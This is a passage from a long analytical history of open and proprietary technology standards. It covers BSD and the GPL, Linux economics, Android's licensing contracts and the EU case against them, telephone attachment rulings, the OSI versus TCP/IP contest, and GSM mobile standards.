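Until 1989, anyone who wanted BSD had to buy an AT&T source licence, because Berkeley's code was mixed with AT&T's. As those licences became more expensive, small companies that wanted only Berkeley's networking code, which let a computer use the internet's TCP/IP protocols, asked Berkeley to supply it separately. Berkeley had written that code itself, and in June 1989 it released the code for a $1,000 fee, on terms that allowed anyone to change, sell or give it away, provided they kept the copyright notices and credited the university. Many people copied it from earlier buyers for free.

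Keith Bostic, a Berkeley programmer, then proposed freeing the rest. He asked volunteers to rewrite hundreds of Unix utilities from their published descriptions, without looking at AT&T's code, and offered them only a mention in the list of contributors. Within 18 months they had replaced nearly all the important ones. Bostic and two colleagues went through the remaining files and removed AT&T's code from all but six kernel files, which they could not easily rewrite. In June 1991 they released everything else. Bill Jolitz wrote replacements for the six missing files within months and put a complete system for ordinary PCs on the internet.

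A company called BSDI began selling a similar system in January 1992 for $995, source code included, and advertised it as 99 percent cheaper than System V. AT&T's Unix subsidiary sued BSDI and then the university, alleging that BSD contained its code and trade secrets, and asked for an injunction to stop distribution. The judge refused the injunction in early 1993 and dismissed all but two of the claims. The university countersued, claiming that AT&T had put Berkeley's code into System V without the credit the licence required. Novell's chief executive preferred to compete in the market rather than in court, and the parties settled in January 1994. Berkeley removed three of the 18,000 files and made small changes to others.

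AT&T's side formally won almost nothing, but the lawsuit left BSD's legal status in doubt for nearly two years. Every project built on the 1991 release had to start again from a version with the disputed code removed. Salus argues that the delay sent users and developers to Linux, which was newer and not the subject of an AT&T lawsuit.

### How the GNU licence works

Linus Torvalds, a student in Helsinki, released the first version of the Linux kernel in 1991. A kernel needs other programs to be useful, and Richard Stallman's GNU project already had a compiler, an editor and many utilities, but no working kernel. *Some Simple Economics of Open Source* (Lerner and Tirole, 2002) recounts that Stallman had been unable to improve a printer program because Xerox would not release its source code. In 1983 he announced GNU, a project to write a complete Unix-like system that everyone could read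 and change. Linux distributions combined Torvalds's kernel with the GNU tools and, by McKusick's estimate, took about half of their utilities from BSD.

Torvalds adopted Stallman's licence, the GNU General Public License (GPL), for Linux in 1992. It is a copyleft licence, so anyone who distributes the program, changed or unchanged, must make the source code available to recipients on the same terms. A company that breaks this condition loses its permission to copy the program and infringes copyright.

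Linux's license requires a company to share the code for its changes only if it distributes the software. A bank can therefore change Linux for its own computers without sharing the changes, but a manufacturer that sells a device containing a changed Linux must share them. In 2003 hobbyists noticed that Linksys, a Cisco subsidiary, was selling a wireless router that ran Linux without offering all the code. Under pressure, Linksys published it, and volunteers used it to build OpenWrt, a replacement system that owners can install on many brands of router.

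The licence allows people to sell copies, and it does not cover every program on the computer. Torvalds stated in a note he added to the kernel's licence that programs which only use the kernel's normal services are separate works, so a company can sell a closed database that runs on Linux.

Berkeley's terms did not require companies to share their improvements, and some of its programmers came to regret this. *Free For All*, a history of free software, describes their feeling that they "gave and gave, while AT&T took". Apple could also build on Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon code and keep the rest of its phone system closed. Under the GPL, a company that contributes to Linux knows that a competitor cannot sell an improved version and keep the improvements secret.

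### Patches and forks

The GPL does not require anyone to send improvements back to Torvalds, or require him to accept them. People cooperate because of other incentives. A programmer who wants a change writes a patch, a text file that lists the lines to remove and add. The patch goes to the maintainer of that part of the kernel, who may reject it, ask for corrections or pass it up. Once Torvalds merges it, the change becomes part of the version that everyone uses.

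A company that keeps a change to the Linux kernel private has to refit it by hand to each new version it uses. If Torvalds merges the change, later contributors have to avoid breaking it. A chip maker that wants every Linux computer to support its next chip therefore saves money by giving the code away, even though it has to put up with the maintainers' objections.

Linux development grew to a far larger scale than Berkeley's. Spinellis compared the recorded history of Linux up to 2016 with a reconstructed history of Unix that runs from Bell Labs through BSD to its descendant FreeBSD. Linux had about 18,500 authors and 48,800 merges, while Unix had 973 authors and 2,500 merges over a longer period. Part of the gap in merges comes from different record-keeping, since Linux developers work on separate copies and combine them constantly, but this is less likely to explain the gap in authors.

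Anyone who dislikes a maintainer's decisions can fork the project by copying the code and developing it independently. Within a few years, BSD forked into NetBSD, which aimed to run on as many kinds of computer as possible, FreeBSD, which concentrated on PCs, and OpenBSD, which concentrated on security. McKusick thought this was healthy because each group could adopt the others' best ideas. Lerner and Tirole, however, consider preventing forks one of a leader's main tasks, because programmers want an audience and each has a smaller one when a project divides.

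The right to fork protects companies that rely on Linux. If Torvalds had begun to favour IBM, its competitors could have copied the entire kernel and continued developing it themselves. Members of the Open Software Foundation had no comparable protection against one another. The kernel has had many temporary forks, including Google's for Android, but none has replaced the version that Torvalds maintains.

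### Why companies paid for it

The economists Lerner and Tirole studied why skilled programmers would work without pay. Some were fixing faults that hindered their own jobs, and others gained a reputation that could lead to a job or to investors. Unlike with a closed program, outsiders can see who wrote each part of an open one, how hard the problem was and how cleverly the programmer solved it. The founders of Sun, Netscape and the Linux company Red Hat had all first shown their ability in open projects.

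This explanation also predicts that volunteers will do less work on ease of use, technical support and compatibility with old software, because such work does not impress other programmers the way elegant kernel code does.

The usual explanation for why companies pay programmers to work on a free operating system is that they sell its complements, the products and services customers buy with it. Suppose a customer will pay up to $50,000 for a working system, including the server, the operating system and installation. If the operating system costs $10,000, the companies selling the rest can collect at most $40,000. If it is free, they can collect up to $50,000, and competition decides how much of the difference they keep and how much the customer saves. With 10,000 customers a year, $100 million a year is at stake, enough to justify paying many programmers to work on the free system.

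The best-known case is IBM, whose chief executive, Louis Gerstner, announced in December 2000 that it would spend $1 billion on Linux the following year. Wilcox (2000) reported in *IBM to spend $1 billion on Linux in 2001* that the company would support Linux on all of its hardware, from portables to mainframes, and in its business software and services. IBM made most of its money from those products, while Sun and Microsoft, two of its main competitors, made some of theirs from their own operating systems. Daniel Frye, who ran IBM's Linux centre, told Computerworld that the company had no interest in having its own Linux edition to sell (*Will IBM Linux budget partially eclipse Sun*).

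Most of IBM's billion dollars cannot have gone to the shared code. Gerstner said that about 1,500 IBM developers were working on Linux. Even at $200,000 each for the year, they would have cost $300 million. *IBM throws more cash at Linux* (Webster, 2001) describes the billion as an investment in new products and reports a further $300 million over three years for support services. IBM paid for a modest part of the kernel and spent far more on products and services it could sell.

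West (2003), in *How open is open enough*, found similar mixtures of open and proprietary layers at Apple and Sun. Gerstner, though, predicted that Sun, Microsoft and the storage company EMC were running the last big proprietary play the industry would see "for a good long while". He was right about Sun, which Oracle bought in 2009 for about $7.4 billion. But less than seven years after the speech, Apple launched the iPhone, another major proprietary product.

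### Microsoft's memos and the division of the market

Microsoft had already considered the threat from open source software in an internal memo that one of its managers, Vinod Valloppillil, wrote in August 1998. Someone leaked it, and Eric Raymond, an open source advocate, published it with his own annotations at the end of October, so it and its successors became known as the "Halloween documents". Microsoft confirmed that the memo was genuine but denied that it represented company policy.

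Valloppillil told his superiors that open source was a direct threat to Microsoft's revenue, especially on servers, and that its quality could match or exceed that of commercial software. He doubted that the company's habit of spreading doubt about competitors would work against it, because there was no single company behind the code to discredit. One remedy he suggested was to "de-commoditize" the protocols computers use to communicate, by adding Microsoft's own extensions so that developers of free software would struggle to keep up. The memo is good evidence of what worried Microsoft but does not prove that the company carried out the plan.

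Valloppillil also argued that commercial quality takes a lot of dull work that open source volunteers avoid, such as power management and step-by-step installers. Lerner and Tirole, who cite this argument, thought it described the past fairly, but noted that open source advocates expected new graphical desktops for Linux to prove him wrong.

The desktops improved a great deal, but most people never switched. The table shows the position in 2025, using the TOP500 ranking of the fastest computers, W3Techs' surveys of websites and StatCounter's counts of page visits.

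| Market | Leading system | Approximate position in 2025 | Who holds the closed layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputers | Linux | All 500 of the fastest, as in every list since November 2017 | Makers of the chips |
| Websites | Linux | A Unix-like system, mostly Linux, runs nine in ten; Windows runs most of the rest | Cloud companies that rent out the servers |
| Desktops and laptops | Windows | 70 percent of visits; Linux has 4 percent | Microsoft |
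| Phones | Android | 72 percent of visits; iOS has nearly all the rest | Google on Android, Apple on iOS |

The website figure overstates Linux's share of all servers, because many companies run Windows on internal machines that web surveys cannot reach.

Windows survived on the desktop because of a network effect. People bought the system that ran the programs they needed, and software companies wrote for the system that most people had. In the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft, the trial judge called this the applications barrier to entry. Microsoft kept the Windows source code to itself, but for most of its history anyone could write and sell a Windows program without asking permission. Because this application layer was open, outsiders built the software that kept customers on Windows. Apple has closed the equivalent layer of the iPhone in most countries, but still attracts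 developers because its customers spend money.

### Android's contracts

Android phones brought the Linux kernel to billions of people who had never chosen Linux. In 2005 Google bought the small company that was developing Android. Google publishes the source code of each new version, and manufacturers pay nothing to use it. The kernel is under the GPL, but Google released most of the rest under the permissive Apache licence, so a manufacturer can keep its own changes to those parts secret.

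Google gave Android away because it feared losing its search business, the source of most of its revenue, as people moved from PCs to phones. The European Commission's *Antitrust* (2018) describes how the company kept control of a system that anyone could copy. The published code covers a phone's basic functions. The Play Store, Google Search, the Chrome browser and Google's other apps are proprietary, and manufacturers must sign contracts with Google to install them.

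The Commission objected to three terms in those contracts. A manufacturer that wanted the Play Store also had to install Google Search and Chrome. Google paid some large manufacturers and mobile networks a share of its advertising revenue if they installed no competing search service on any of their Android devices. And a manufacturer that wanted Google's apps on any phone had to promise not to sell "even a single" device running a version of Android that Google had not approved.

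The last term let Google use its app store to limit what manufacturers did with Android's open code. The Commission found that Google's conditions had prevented several large manufacturers from developing and selling devices based on Fire OS, Amazon's fork of Android. They were free to copy the fork, but if they used it they would have lost the Play Store on all their other phones. The Play Store accounted for more than 90 percent of the apps downloaded on Android devices outside China, and customers could not lawfully download the store itself.

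Google argued that it needed the restriction to stop Android from splitting into incompatible versions. The history of Unix makes this a reasonable fear. The Commission replied that Google could have set technical standards for the phones that carried its apps without also restricting a manufacturer's other phones. It also rejected the argument that Google needed the bundle to earn back its investment, noting that the Play Store alone brought in billions of dollars a year.

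The evidence on search was less clear-cut. In 2016 Google handled more than 95 percent of searches on Android devices and less than 25 percent of those on Windows phones, which came with Microsoft's Bing already installed. Some of that gap must reflect who bought Windows phones, but it is too large for the quality of Google's search alone to explain.

The Commission fined Google €4.34 billion. In 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the part of the decision about revenue sharing and reduced the fine to €4.125 billion. On July 2, 2026, the Court of Justice of the European Union dismissed Google's appeal in *Google Android* (2026), upholding the rulings against both the bundling and the ban on forks. The judgment settles the law, but it does not establish that forks would have succeeded, because the court held that the Commission did not have to show what the market would have looked like without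 the contracts.

Huawei's experience gives a better idea of how much the closed layer is worth. In May 2019 the US government restricted American companies' dealings with the Chinese manufacturer. Huawei could still use the open-source Android code, but Google could no longer supply its apps for new models. Huawei's phone sales outside China fell steeply, although the loss of advanced chips from 2020 contributed. Inside China, where phones did not carry Google's apps anyway, customers had much less reason to switch brands.

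### Better technology or a shared commodity

One popular explanation of Linux's success is that open development produced a better system, because thousands of people could find and fix its faults. Another is that buyers wanted a common base that no supplier owned, even if it was somewhat worse. Mark Zuckerberg used both explanations in 2024 when he compared Meta's open AI models with Linux.

The order of events favours the second explanation, at least for business customers. In *Open-Weight Déjà Vu* (peteridah, 2026), a former Sun administrator remembers the Linux of the late 1990s as fragmented, with unreliable hardware support, while the commercial Unixes were mature and had companies answerable for them. When IBM made its announcement, a Gartner analyst said that large corporate clients were still holding back from major commitments. IBM and others decided that they wanted Linux, then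 paid to make it good enough for banks. Quality counted earlier in scientific computing, where users had the skill to adapt the system themselves. Shell, for example, was already buying a 1,024-server Linux machine from IBM to analyse geological data.

People wanted a shared system long before Linux. DARPA wanted one in 1979, and so did the manufacturers who founded the Open Software Foundation in 1988. These efforts failed partly because rivals ran both consortia, and each company still hoped to sell its own superior version. The GPL made that much less tempting.

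BSD was also a free alternative to AT&T's Unix and had been in use for much longer than Linux, so neither quality nor the wish for a commodity explains why Linux pulled ahead. The lawsuit came at a bad time for BSD, just as cheap PCs became powerful enough to run Unix. The GPL may also have reassured companies that their competitors would not take the code private. Once Linux was ahead, more companies wrote drivers and programs for it, which attracted more users. All of this happened within a few years, so it is hard to say how much each factor mattered.

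Muffett draws a bolder lesson from Unix, that a strategy based on openness will eventually win. He remembers the secrecy rules as a pointless nuisance that universities largely ignored, and says that Linux turned Unix into a commodity. That is a fair description of servers, but not of the desktop, where Linux has been free and capable for three decades but its potential users could not modify it and wanted their existing programs to run. The companies that paid for Linux sold servers, chips and services, and few had much to gain from a polished desktop. Desktop Linux therefore lacked a sponsor as much as any technical ability. Google had a reason to pay for a polished phone system, and Android became easy to use.

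Companies that no longer had to rent an operating system could spend the savings on building something else, and peteridah points out that the cloud companies grew far more powerful than Sun had ever been. They also benefit because the GPL requires a company to share its changes to a program only if it distributes the program. A cloud company that runs a changed Linux on its own computers and rents out their use has not distributed it, so it may keep the changes to itself. In 2007 the Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, published the Affero GPL, which requires anyone who changes a program and lets others use it over a network to offer those users the source. Linux still uses the older GPL.

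## Computer networks: company protocols, OSI and TCP/IP

The 1956 decree kept AT&T out of the computer business but left it running most of the American telephone network, which computers in different cities needed in order to exchange data. AT&T and its subsidiaries (the Bell System) owned the lines and exchanges and rented telephones to customers. AT&T's tariff, the terms of service it filed with regulators, prohibited customers from attaching equipment it had not supplied.

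### Hush-A-Phone and Carterfone

AT&T's ban covered even the Hush-A-Phone, a plastic cup that fitted over a telephone's mouthpiece and kept other people in the room from overhearing. About 40,000 were in use in 1950, compared with more than 35 million Bell telephones. When AT&T found one, it asked the customer to remove it and could cut off service to anyone who refused.

*The Myth of Hush-A-Phone v. United States* (Tran, 2019) shows that Hush-A-Phone started the case, contrary to the popular story that AT&T sued the small company to crush it. In December 1948, after some of its distributors had given up selling the cup, the company complained to the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate telephone service. The FCC took seven years to decide. It accepted that the cup gave callers some privacy and did not damage the network, but it ruled for AT&T because the cup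 made speech slightly harder to understand.

In November 1956 a federal appeals court in Washington reversed that decision. AT&T did not object to customers cupping a hand around the mouthpiece, which muffled speech in the same way, and the judges saw no reason to forbid a device that left the hand free to write. They held that customers could use their telephones in ways that were "privately beneficial without being publicly detrimental".

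AT&T conceded as little as possible in its revised tariff, which still banned every device that made an electrical connection. The company also applied the ban to the Carterfone, even though it made no electrical connection. Thomas Carter had invented the device to link a telephone to a two-way radio. A radio operator laid the telephone's handset in a cradle, which carried voices between the telephone and the radio by sound and magnetic induction. Carter sold about 3,500 Carterfones between 1959 and 1966, then challenged the tariff.

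AT&T argued that it could not be responsible for the network unless it controlled every part of it, and that outside manufacturers would resist any improvement that made their products obsolete. In *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), the FCC replied that AT&T could publish technical standards, revise them when the network changed and refuse devices that caused real harm. Owners of outdated equipment would have to adapt it or stop using it. The FCC struck out the ban for all outside devices, not only the Carterfone, because otherwise every inventor would have had to fight the same case.

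### What the rulings changed for modems

A modem converts a computer's data into tones that a telephone line can carry, and a modem at the other end converts them back. Under the old rules, customers who wanted to connect a modem directly to the line had to get it from AT&T. Otherwise, they could use an acoustic coupler, which held a telephone handset in two rubber cups while the modem played tones into the mouthpiece and picked up tones from the earpiece. The coupler needed no electrical connection, but it was slow, and noise in the room could corrupt the data.

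After Carterfone, AT&T let customers connect their own modems, but only through a protective box that AT&T supplied. The FCC noted in 1969 that the new terms also reserved dialling equipment for the telephone company. More than 10,000 of the boxes for modems were in use by January 1972, according to *The FCC, Jurisdictional Disputes and Direct Connection of CPE* (customers' own equipment), from the online History of Computer Communications. State regulators studied 1,523 cases and announced in 1973 that customers' equipment had damaged the service. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between that equipment and AT&T's.

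The danger was real, though. The FCC had assumed that a battery-powered answering machine made by Phonemate was harmless, but a design fault could make it cause harm in some circumstances. AT&T and Phonemate settled the matter by putting a protective circuit in every machine.

In October 1975 the FCC extended that solution to the whole market. Any device that met its technical criteria could plug into the network without a box from AT&T. The 112 pages of rules were workable because harm to a telephone line comes from things like excessive voltage, which a laboratory can measure before a product goes on sale. Telephone companies and state regulators lost their last court challenge in 1977, almost 29 years after Hush-A-Phone's complaint. Independent companies could then sell cheap modems that plugged into the wall, and the bulletin boards that helped spread PGP in 1991 relied on them.

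### Three kinds of protocol

Computers need protocols, shared rules for the format and order of messages, to exchange data over a network. In 1974 IBM introduced Systems Network Architecture (SNA), a proprietary set of protocols that linked its mainframes to terminals and printers. The Computer History Museum describes SNA as the dominant protocol in large companies for decades. It suited customers who bought everything from IBM, but it made adding another manufacturer's computer difficult.

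Researchers outside IBM were working on packet switching, which divides a message into small blocks that travel separately. ARPA, later DARPA, had been running a packet network called the ARPANET since 1969. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) describes a dispute over how much such a network should do. IBM and Europe's telephone monopolies wanted "virtual circuits", in which the network sets up a path for each connection, as it does for a telephone call. The French researcher Louis Pouzin preferred "datagrams", packets that the network routes separately while the computers at either end deal with any losses.

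An international group led by Vint Cerf agreed on a datagram protocol in 1975, but the telephone companies' standards committee rejected it as risky and untested. Cerf left the group in frustration and joined ARPA, where he and Bob Kahn developed the protocols now known as TCP/IP. The Internet Protocol (IP) gives each packet an address and passes it from one network to the next. The Transmission Control Protocol (TCP) numbers the data, resends any that is lost and puts it back in order.

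Many of Cerf's former colleagues joined a different project, Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) began in 1977 at Britain's suggestion. They hoped to free computer users from IBM and the telephone monopolies. OSI divided networking into seven layers, from the cables at the bottom to email and file transfer at the top, and separate committees wrote standards for each. Customers with equipment from different manufacturers, such as General Motors, liked the idea. By the mid-1980s IBM and other large computer makers, European governments and the US government had endorsed OSI.

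Supporters of both OSI and TCP/IP called their protocols open, but they meant different things by it.

| | SNA | OSI | TCP/IP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could read the design | Outsiders saw what IBM chose to publish | Anyone who bought paper copies from ISO | Anyone, free |
| Who had a say in it | IBM | Any interested party, through formal committees | ARPA's contractors at first, later any engineer who took part |
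| Where working code came from | IBM | Each manufacturer separately | Berkeley and others, with ARPA's money |
| Who could use the main network | Each customer ran its own | Few large OSI networks existed | Researchers only; its managers barred commercial traffic from the backbone until 1992 |

OSI gave outsiders a much greater say than TCP/IP did in the 1970s, and TCP/IP was much easier to obtain and use.

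### Why TCP/IP spread

OSI's committees had trouble choosing between competing designs. The computer experts wanted datagrams and the telephone engineers wanted virtual circuits, so the standard included both. The transport layer, which does the job of TCP, came in five versions. Two manufacturers could therefore follow the standard and still build machines that could not communicate. If a standard offers two options at each of five points and two manufacturers choose at random, they will agree on all five only once in 32 times. Governments had to publish "profiles" that listed which options to buy.

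The committees were also slow. Each standard went through four formal stages, and delegates even argued over whether to write "will comply" or "should comply". Some participants benefited from the delay. In a book that Russell quotes, the American delegate John Day recalled that IBM's representatives exploited quarrels between the other participants and "played them like a violin".

The TCP/IP designers had a single sponsor and could test their ideas in working programs. ARPA paid to have the protocols added to popular operating systems, especially Berkeley's version of Unix. Berkeley Unix users got working network code with the system, and in 1989 Berkeley also released that code separately. Marc Levilion, who worked for IBM in France, told Russell that OSI was much more complete but expensive, while TCP/IP was "something that's free, available, you just have to load it".

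ARPA also forced its contractors to adopt TCP/IP to stay connected, by ending support for the ARPANET's original protocol on January 1, 1983. It could do this because it paid for the network, which had only a few hundred computers. Nobody could force such a change on the later internet. Its engineers defined a new version of IP in 1996, and by 2013 that version carried only about 1 percent of traffic.

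### The American mandate for OSI

Meanwhile, another part of the US government, the National Bureau of Standards (renamed NIST in 1988), was promoting OSI. The bureau and the Defense Department could not agree on a protocol, and in May 1983 they asked the National Research Council to compare TCP with its OSI equivalent. The council's report, published in February 1985, recommended that the military move gradually to OSI. History of Computer Communications calls the report a decisive contribution to the consensus behind OSI. According to its section *The NBS in Action*, the bureau's network for testing new OSI products fell behind schedule because the bureau had moved resources to a trade show demonstration.

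In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy computers that followed OSI, starting in August 1990. It published a profile known as GOSIP, which "shall be used" whenever agencies acquired comparable networking products, according to NIST's 1991 version of the rule. The rule governed purchases but could not make agencies use what they bought. In 1994 Tech Monitor reported that observers believed agencies had left most of these OSI products in their wrapping. Nobody seems to have counted the unopened products, so the claim is better evidence of the rule's reputation than of its exact effect.

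That year a federal panel concluded that no single family of protocols met all of the government's needs, and NIST proposed to drop the requirement. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publications (FIPS) 146-2* (1995) did so in May of the following year, leaving agencies free to choose either OSI or the internet's standards. Mandates do not always fail, and European governments had far more success with a mandatory standard for mobile telephones. But the American rule required agencies to buy products for a network that hardly anyone used while a working alternative was growing.

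### Why the larger network keeps winning

An example shows why that mattered so much. Suppose networks A and B cannot exchange messages. A has 100,000 users, while B is better designed but has 20,000. A newcomer values A's features at $20 and B's at $50, plus $1 for every 1,000 people they can reach on the network.

Joining A is therefore worth $20 + $100 = $120, and joining B is worth $50 + $20 = $70. The newcomer chooses A, although B would be the better choice if both were the same size. That makes A larger and slightly more attractive to the next person. B's higher quality outweighs A's size only if A's lead falls below 30,000 users.

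A sponsor could reverse this by paying newcomers to join B. The first newcomer would need just over $50. The necessary payment would fall by $1 for every 1,000 people who joined, reaching zero after 50,000, when B would have 70,000 users. The average payment would be $25 and the total about $1.25 million. If the sponsor waited until another 40,000 people had joined A, the payments would have to start at $90 and continue for 90,000 newcomers, for a total of about $4 million.

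The other remedy is a gateway, a computer that translates messages between the two networks. Few gateways translate everything, so the choice depends on how much of a contact's value remains after translation, as the table shows.

| Situation | Value of joining A | Value of joining B | Newcomers choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | $120 | $70 | A |
| $51 payment for joining B | $120 | $121 | B |
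| Gateway that preserves half the value | $130 | $120 | A |
| Gateway that preserves three quarters | $135 | $145 | B |
| Perfect gateway | $140 | $170 | B |

The gateway helps B win only if it preserves more than five eighths of the value. Even a poor gateway makes A slightly more valuable to its users, but a good one removes A's advantage, so A's owner has a reason to refuse it.

The example assumes that people consider only a network's present size. If everyone expected B to take over, they would join it at once. Government endorsements of OSI were partly an attempt to create that expectation, which lasted for several years. But people who needed a network for their work in 1988 had to reach computers that were already connected, and ARPA had funded the network that was already ahead.

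Chiappa (2013), in *OSI*, a message to a mailing list on internet history, calls Russell's account pretty accurate but thinks it focuses too much on committees. Chiappa, who took part in the internet's early development, considers TCP/IP's head start in users "a really Big Deal". The arithmetic supports this, since a large enough lead can outweigh a difference in quality. The free code and OSI's delays still matter for explaining how TCP/IP got that lead.

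In 1987 Marshall Rose and Dwight Cass published a method for running OSI's applications over TCP/IP. It let OSI's email and directory programs use the larger TCP/IP network, but it also removed a reason to install the rest of OSI. Some parts of OSI survived in this way. The certificates that identify secure websites still use a format that came from OSI's directory standard.

### Russell's objection to the simple story

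The Internet Hall of Fame (2015), which honours the network's pioneers, credits the Internet's victory to "open community-based design" and continuous testing of code, and blames OSI's failure on cumbersome committees. Russell agrees that the committees were cumbersome but thinks openness caused the problem. Because anyone interested could join, OSI admitted companies with incompatible aims, including some that preferred it to fail. TCP/IP's designers worked inside a small community of ARPA contractors, and government money shielded them from commercial and diplomatic pressure.

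*The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* (Russell, 2014) opens with slides that David Clark, a leading internet engineer, showed in 1992. Clark contrasted an open process, in which everyone is heard, with a closed one, which makes progress. In the same talk he presented the internet engineers' best-known slogan, which rejects "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code".

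Russell's other example is a revolt at the engineers' meeting that July. The internet was running short of addresses, and some of its leaders recommended considering an OSI protocol as part of the solution. Russell says the engineers were so prejudiced against OSI that they howled in protest and sacked the leaders. Dave Crocker, who sat on the group that managed the internet's standards work, calls this a gross mischaracterisation. Crocker (2013), in *OSI*, recalls that the OSI protocol had a reasonable chance of selection, and that the engineers were angry because the leaders had chosen it before the community finished comparing the candidates. If so, they were defending an open procedure. Crocker had a side to defend, but his involvement also meant he knew how the other candidates stood.

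Russell argues persuasively that outsiders had little influence over TCP/IP in the 1970s. His claim that openness killed OSI is harder to establish, because OSI's price, many options and late start also hurt it. As he acknowledges, committees open to rivals have produced successful standards in other fields. Free documents and code also explain much of TCP/IP's spread, regardless of who designed it.

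### Closed services on open protocols

TCP/IP delivers packets regardless of what they contain, so a company needs nobody's permission to build a closed service on top of it. Email stayed open because it has its own shared protocol, which lets a Gmail user write to someone whose employer runs its own mail server. Facebook and WhatsApp did not adopt a shared protocol for exchanging messages with other companies' services, and each keeps its users' accounts and contacts on its own servers.

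Google launched its chat service, Google Talk, in 2005 on an open protocol called XMPP. From 2006 its users could exchange messages with people on other companies' servers. In 2013 Google introduced a replacement, Hangouts, which lacked that connection. Twitter also became more closed in January 2023, when it cut off the independent apps that many people used for reading and posting. Developers could not switch to another supplier, because only Twitter ran the service.

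Since March 2024, the European Union's Digital Markets Act has required Meta to let competing services that request it exchange messages with WhatsApp and Messenger users in the EU. Meta announced the first two services to connect to WhatsApp, the small newcomers BirdyChat and Haiket, only in November 2025. Such a gateway helps small services most, but it covers only basic functions, and users have to opt in.

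Many services also rent their computers from a few cloud companies. On October 20, 2025, a fault at Amazon's data centres in Virginia disrupted Snapchat, the messaging service Signal and many others, although the internet's protocols were working normally.

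## Mobile telephone standards: GSM, CDMA and secret ciphers

The American order to buy OSI products achieved little, but in the same years European governments imposed a digital mobile telephone standard that most of the world later adopted. GSM (Global System for Mobile Communications) was more open than IBM's network protocols and less open than TCP/IP. Anyone could read its specifications, which ran to about 10,000 pages, and build a phone from them. But selling the phone required licences for the patents on the required methods, and the ciphers that protected calls were secret.

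### One standard in Europe, several in the United States

In the 1980s the FCC had approved a single analogue mobile phone system for the whole United States, while most European countries had their own systems, and a phone bought in one country often did not work in the next. In 1982 Europe's telephone administrations set up a committee to design a common digital system, which became GSM. In 1987 the European Community's governments agreed to clear radio spectrum for it. The original law (on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database) required each country to reserve the bands 905–914 and 950–959 MHz exclusively for GSM by January 1991. In September 1987, operators from 13 countries promised to deploy it.

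*Comparison of Wireless Standards-Setting* (Tan, 2001) distinguishes between standards that firms develop in the market, standards that institutions agree on by consensus, and standards that governments impose. GSM began as a consensus standard, which governments later imposed.

In the United States, the FCC let each buyer choose a system when it began auctioning spectrum for digital phones in December 1994. *Standards in wireless telephone networks* (Gandal, Salant and Waverman, 2003) describes the four systems that operators used. GSM, TDMA and iDEN give each call its own time slots on a channel. In CDMA, which the San Diego company Qualcomm developed, many calls share the same frequencies at once, and the receiver separates them by a code. By 2003 CDMA, TDMA and GSM each covered nearly the whole country, although no regulator had required it.

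Rival systems did less harm in mobile telephony than in computer networks. A CDMA customer could call a GSM customer because the operators passed calls to one another, so nobody had to join the largest network to reach the most people. But a single standard let customers use their phones abroad (roaming) and let factories make one design in huge numbers.

### How much the mandate achieved

By the end of 1993 Europe had more than a million GSM users. The FCC did not finish its first auction until March 1995, when every European country already had at least one GSM operator. At the end of 2000 there were about 72 mobile subscriptions for every 100 people in Finland and 74 in Britain, but only 39 in the United States. GSM passed a billion subscribers worldwide in 2004 and two billion in 2006, about four fifths of all mobile users.

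The best evidence on the mandate itself is Gruber and Verboven's *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation* (2001), which compares 140 countries from 1981 to 1997. In its model, the growth rate was 6 to 7 percent a year lower in countries with several competing analogue systems than in countries with one. For digital systems the estimated slowdown was 8 to 13 percent, but the standard error was about 15, so the true effect could have been zero. Only eight of the 87 countries with digital service had more than one system, so there was little to compare.

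Koski and Kretschmer (2005), in *Entry, Standards and Competition*, studied industrialised countries from 1991 to 2000. They found that a mandated standard led to earlier digital service and faster adoption, but that operators sharing a standard competed less on price. The adoption result is fragile, because it became statistically significant only after they corrected for the different launch dates and for the way prices respond to demand. Nokia, which had benefited greatly from GSM, helped fund the study.

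The two economists also found slower adoption in the United States, Canada and Mexico, where customers paid to receive calls as well as make them. They could not separate the effect of this pricing from that of the three countries' other distinguishing features, but the pricing probably explains part of the gap with Europe.

Gruber and Verboven estimated that a country which licensed its first operator late would not catch up with otherwise similar countries until about 2002. Europe's early agreement on spectrum and equipment therefore gave it a lead that had little to do with whether one standard is better than three. Outside Europe, governments and operators were free to choose, and many picked GSM because it already worked and its phones were cheap. Bach (2000), in *International Cooperation and the Logic of Networks*, credits the single European market with giving the region's manufacturers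 the scale to become world leaders. The mandate helped GSM abroad indirectly, by creating a large group of early customers. Roaming must have mattered most in small countries, whose people cross borders often, but neither statistical study measured it separately.

Europe tried to repeat the success with the third generation of networks (3G), which carried data much faster. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which had taken over GSM in 1989, chose a system called UMTS or WCDMA before any equipment for it existed. ETSI members' votes depended on their European sales, and Qualcomm had almost none. After Qualcomm appealed to American and European regulators, the European Commission allowed other 3G systems, although most European operators wanted WCDMA.

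European operators were supposed to offer 3G by the end of 2002, but none met the deadline. In January 2003 WCDMA had 160,000 subscribers worldwide, while CDMA2000, an upgrade of Qualcomm's earlier system, had almost 32 million. Gandal and colleagues warned that Europe's choice might prove very costly. Europe and Japan had hoped for one design on one worldwide band. *Wireless Infrastructure* (2015) describes this plan as a failure, partly because cheaper and more modular equipment gave operators more choice.

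WCDMA nevertheless overtook its rival, because GSM operators had most of the world's customers and upgraded to it. In 2008 Qualcomm dropped its own fourth-generation design in favour of LTE, the successor to WCDMA. But WCDMA uses the coding method that Qualcomm had proved in markets where operators could choose it. A strict worldwide mandate for GSM in 1990 would probably have delayed that method.

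### Essential patents and fair terms

Under ETSI's policy (2022), a patent is essential to a standard if, for technical reasons, nobody can make equipment that complies with the standard without infringing the patent. Such patents are usually called standard-essential patents. Cost is not a technical reason, so a patent on the only affordable method is not essential if a more expensive method would also comply.

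When ETSI learns of a patent that is essential to a standard, it asks the owner to promise in writing, within three months, to license it on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms. The owner cannot withdraw the promise, and anyone who later buys the patent inherits it. If the owner refuses before ETSI has published the standard, the members look for a method that avoids the patent, and stop work if they find none. If the owner refuses after publication, they can vote to rewrite the standard to avoid the patent.

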